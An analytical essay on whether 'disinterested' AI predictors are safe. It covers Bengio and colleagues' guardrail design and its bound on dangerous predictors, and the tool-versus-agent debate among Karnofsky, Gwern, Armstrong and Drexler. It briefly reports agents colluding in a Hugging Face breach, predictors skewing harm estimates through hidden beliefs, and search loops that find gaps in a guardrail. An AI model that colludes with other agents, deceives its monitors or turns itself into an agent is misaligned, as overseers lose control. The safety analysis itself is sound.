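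Bengio and colleagues express the rule as a symmetry. If two futures are equally likely given the past, swapping them should not change how training treats a predictor. In their example, a marker moves left or right along a line at random, and the published forecast can influence each step. A predictor that satisfies the symmetry can't steer the marker towards a point on the right from both sides, because the mirror image of its behaviour would steer towards the matching point on the left. It could still steer the marker towards the middle, which is its own mirror image. It is unclear how much the symmetry would help with the bank, where a run and a quiet year are not equally likely. Most of the protection there seems to come from the plain ban on selecting by results.

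### The choice of forecast and the guardrail

Some forecasts will still change their own outcomes, so something has to decide which of them to publish. In this design, a forecast q of an event y must satisfy

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

where Q is the predictor and "do" means that somebody actually publishes the forecast. The forecast has to remain correct after people react to it. In the bank example, both 30% and 95% pass. Ordinary software outside the predictor chooses between them by a written rule that people can inspect, such as taking the one with the lower risk of harm. That rule picks 30%.

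Before releasing an answer, the software also applies a guardrail. The designers name a harm in advance, and the predictor estimates how likely that harm is if the software releases the answer and if it withholds it. The software withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of the harm, log(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p, by more than a set limit. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and the chance of a run without any forecast is 30%. If publishing a 95% forecast would raise that chance to 95%, the log-odds would rise by 3.8, and the software would withhold the forecast. If publishing a 30% forecast would leave the chance at 30%, the software would release it.

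The guardrail's obvious weakness is that it relies on the predictor's own estimates of how dangerous its answers are. A predictor would be dangerous if it underestimated harm in just the cases where that mattered. The main theorem is about how likely training is to produce such a predictor.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the named harm by more than a set amount. They sort all possible predictors into bands with about the same training penalty. The theorem then states that, at every stage of training,

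chance that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of predictors in any band that are dangerous before training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. The chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most R times C. If R is one in a trillion, that bound is one in a billion when C is 1,000 and 1% when C is ten billion.

They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would need many mistakes that fit together. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot might have to wrongly approve 100 crucial replies to each of 100 healthy users, or 10,000 in all, to cause them severe harm. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^-20,000. They expect C to be modest because consequence-invariant training gives no signal favouring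 the dangerous predictors.

The theorem follows by simple algebra from the definitions of C and R, so what it guarantees depends on their sizes, which nobody can calculate in practice. The chatbot example is a weak guide to R because mistakes are seldom independent. A predictor with one misconception, such as failing to recognize emotional dependence as harmful, may approve all 10,000 replies for the same reason. If 1% of predictors shared that misconception, R would be at least 1%. Bengio and colleagues don't assume independence in the theorem, and they acknowledge that the argument for a small R could fail if harmful errors lie where the training penalty hardly changes. They propose testing the claim by training many predictors from random starting points and searching each band for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim, though it could still be false if researchers found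 none.

They also answer the objection that a network might contain beliefs that never appear in its answers and use them to skew its estimates of harm. The design requires the predictor to give its reasons as plain statements, each with its own probability, so that a false reason tends to be inconsistent with the others. This makes deception harder, but they accept that it doesn't solve the problem for beliefs the network can't put into words.

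### What the argument assumes and excludes

The argument holds only if nobody has selected the data to steer the result, the predictor understands questions as people mean them, the designers have specified the right harm, and the guardrail would be good enough if the predictor were perfect. The condition about the guardrail is a large assumption, because many answers that each add a little risk could together add a lot.

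The argument doesn't cover people who misuse an honest predictor, honest mistakes that come from too little data or computing power, several predictors that interact, or agents that use the predictor as a part. These exclusions are reasonable in a paper about one component, but they leave out most of what has gone wrong so far, including the attack by agents on Hugging Face.

The argument also does not show that any existing language model is safe. The paper states what the labelling software must achieve but gives no finished method, and the predictor would not start from an ordinary language model. Bengio and colleagues offer a fallback for readers who doubt their estimates of C and R. With enough computing power, the predictor should approach the honest probabilities, and guarded use of the predictor should then be as safe as guarded use of those probabilities. But this result concerns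 the limit of increasing computing power, and a company would have to stop training well before reaching it.

The paper helps those who argue that danger requires goals, because it gives a detailed reason to think that a very capable system could lack them. It also identifies the conditions that training would have to meet and shows how demanding they are. Saying that a system "only predicts" would be reassuring about loss of control if it meant that the system's training met all these conditions, but nobody can yet claim that of a product.

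### The case for tools

The idea of limiting AI to giving advice is older than language models. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, quotes much of his argument. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can ask for another. The software has no goal that deceiving the driver would serve. Karnofsky said that tools and agents both start by calculating which action would best achieve some result. A tool then displays that action, along with the reasons for it and the alternatives, while an agent carries it out. Because programmers can usually separate the two steps, he thought we should picture advanced AI as a tool by default.

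Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied the same year. He argued that Google Maps is safe largely because its programmers understand what makes a route good and its users can tell roughly what will happen if they follow it. A general planner would search through plans that nobody could check in full. It would also have to decide which of a plan's many consequences to mention, which requires knowing what people care about. On this view, a powerful tool needs much of the same safety work as an agent.

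Others argued that a report is itself an action. If a program treats its reader's reaction as part of the problem, the best solution may depend on how it words the answer. A defender of tools answered that someone would have to build this in deliberately, since ordinary software works out the answer and its presentation separately. That is true of Google Maps but less clearly true of a chatbot trained on people's ratings, because those ratings reward the wording and the content together.

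### Whether tools stay tools

Gwern argues that people would not keep their systems as tools even if tools were safe, partly because human checking is slow. If a program takes nine minutes to find an answer and a person takes one minute to check it, checking takes 10% of the total time. If the program becomes 100 times faster, checking takes 92%, and speeding up the program further can't save much more time. So as the program improves, its owner gains more by removing the person. Gwern writes that in chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, the human partners once added a great deal, but from about 2007 their mistakes increasingly decided games.

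He also argues that agents will be more intelligent. A system that can choose what to look up, which data to learn from and how long to think about a question should learn faster than one that takes whatever it is given. An agent can also always decline to act, so the best agent can do at least as well as the best tool. This last argument is weaker than it looks because it compares the best possible systems, while a real agent has to learn when not to act, which may take a lot of data and some serious mistakes. It also doesn't show whether the extra performance is worth the risk.

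Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, suggests a more direct route in *Tools want to become agents*. If someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available, the tool itself is one of those resources. For many goals, the best plan may therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, or to ensure that people keep consulting it and following its advice.

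One reader objected that a tool with a limited job and an instruction to stop would not create an agent that carries on. Another answered that the tool could recommend a plan to create such an agent and then stop as instructed. The second reader seems right, but Armstrong's title claims more than his argument supports. A tool can rank a plan highly without wanting anyone to adopt it, and his argument requires only that a user follow the tool's advice.

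K. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the fullest defence of the other side in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that advanced AI need not be one agent with one aim. Separate systems could propose plans, criticize them, predict how people would judge them and carry out limited tasks, while people made the important choices. He thought these services together could do everything a single agent could, including develop better AI. If he was right, Gwern's comparison between a bare tool and an agent leaves out the agent's strongest competitor, which is a collection of such services.

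### What companies have built since

ChatGPT came out in November 2022 as a tool in Karnofsky's sense, and OpenAI announced plugins for it less than four months later. Since then, tools that act have overtaken tools that read in the downloads Stein counted, and Anthropic has made its programming agent ask for permission less often by default. Gwern was right about the direction and about the main reason for it, which was that companies and their customers wanted the work done. Armstrong's route, in which a tool recommends its own conversion into an agent, has not been necessary because people were already making the conversion, usually one convenient step at a time.

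Gwern's claim about intelligence also has some support. The language models that plan best had further training on reasoning problems, in which they learned to choose their own intermediate steps. Choosing those steps is a kind of agency inside the calculation, and it needs no connection to the outside world. So a company that wanted the best adviser would probably not choose a pure predictor.

Karnofsky was right that producing a plan can be separated from carrying it out, since ordinary software still executes the actions specified in a language model's output. But a programmer can easily turn the tool into an agent by replacing the line of code that displays the plan with one that runs it.

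The record on Drexler's proposal is mixed. Many systems divide the work, with one model acting and another program scoring or monitoring it. Bengio and colleagues' design divides it only partly, because the separate software that decides what to release relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm. But in the Hugging Face breach, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to work together. Separation is a poor safeguard if the parts are good at hacking and training has rewarded them for passing tests. The breach is much weaker evidence about separate predictors that gain nothing by cooperating.

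### One loop away from an agent

Even a perfect disinterested predictor would be easy to convert. Somebody could write a short program that does the following:

1. It takes a goal and asks a language model for 1,000 possible next actions.
2. It asks the predictor how likely the goal is after each action.
3. It carries out the action with the highest probability, records the result and starts again.

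In the route Christiano describes, a program uses a predictor to predict the results of many actions, then picks the action that best serves a goal. The predictor does not pursue the goal or slant its answers toward it, yet the whole program is an agent, and it becomes a better one as the predictor becomes more accurate. An ability that a model already has but that no software yet uses is called an overhang. A strong predictor would have a planning overhang, because it would already have most of what a good planner needs, and the loop that requests predictions and picks actions would be easy to write. Danger could then increase suddenly without any new training.

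The loop also weakens the guardrail. Suppose that the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 1,000. That rate is low for somebody who asks a single question, but a program that searches through 1,000 harmful actions has a 63% chance of finding at least one that the guardrail approves, if the errors are independent. Picking the action with the highest score has a similar effect, since the score may be highest where the predictor has overestimated most. Bengio and colleagues also think it would be very hard to write a definition of harm that could withstand a determined search for gaps. This is a good reason for the theorem to exclude agents, as it does, and for others not to extend it to agents.

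A model can be assessed by what it does alone or by what it could do with a small addition. Assessing it alone is more definite, because a tester can examine the model that exists but not every possible addition. If any addition counted, however large, every system would be dangerous, even a pocket calculator, because the addition could supply all the danger itself.

To exclude cases like the calculator, the rule should count an addition only if it is easy to make and likely to be made, and if the model contributes most of the resulting ability. Researchers can check the model's contribution by keeping the addition the same and replacing the model with a worse one. If the predictor guesses at random, the loop above produces an agent that acts at random, but the army is just as dangerous without the calculator.

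Likelihood matters as much as cost. Suppose that a predictor used alone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious accident in a year, that the same predictor in a loop has a 1 in 100 chance, and that there is a 30% chance that somebody builds the loop. The overall chance is

0.7 × 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.0031

or about 1 in 330. Nearly all of it comes from the addition, and a test of the predictor alone would have understated the risk by a factor of about 30. The figures are made up, but what companies have done since 2022 suggests that 30% would be a low estimate for a useful model.

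It also matters who can add a loop that uses the predictor to choose actions. A developer that keeps the predictor on its own computers can limit the number of questions and watch for a customer who asks it to score thousands of actions by how well they serve one goal. Publishing the weights gives up both controls, so a developer that does this should assess the predictor as though somebody had already written the loop.
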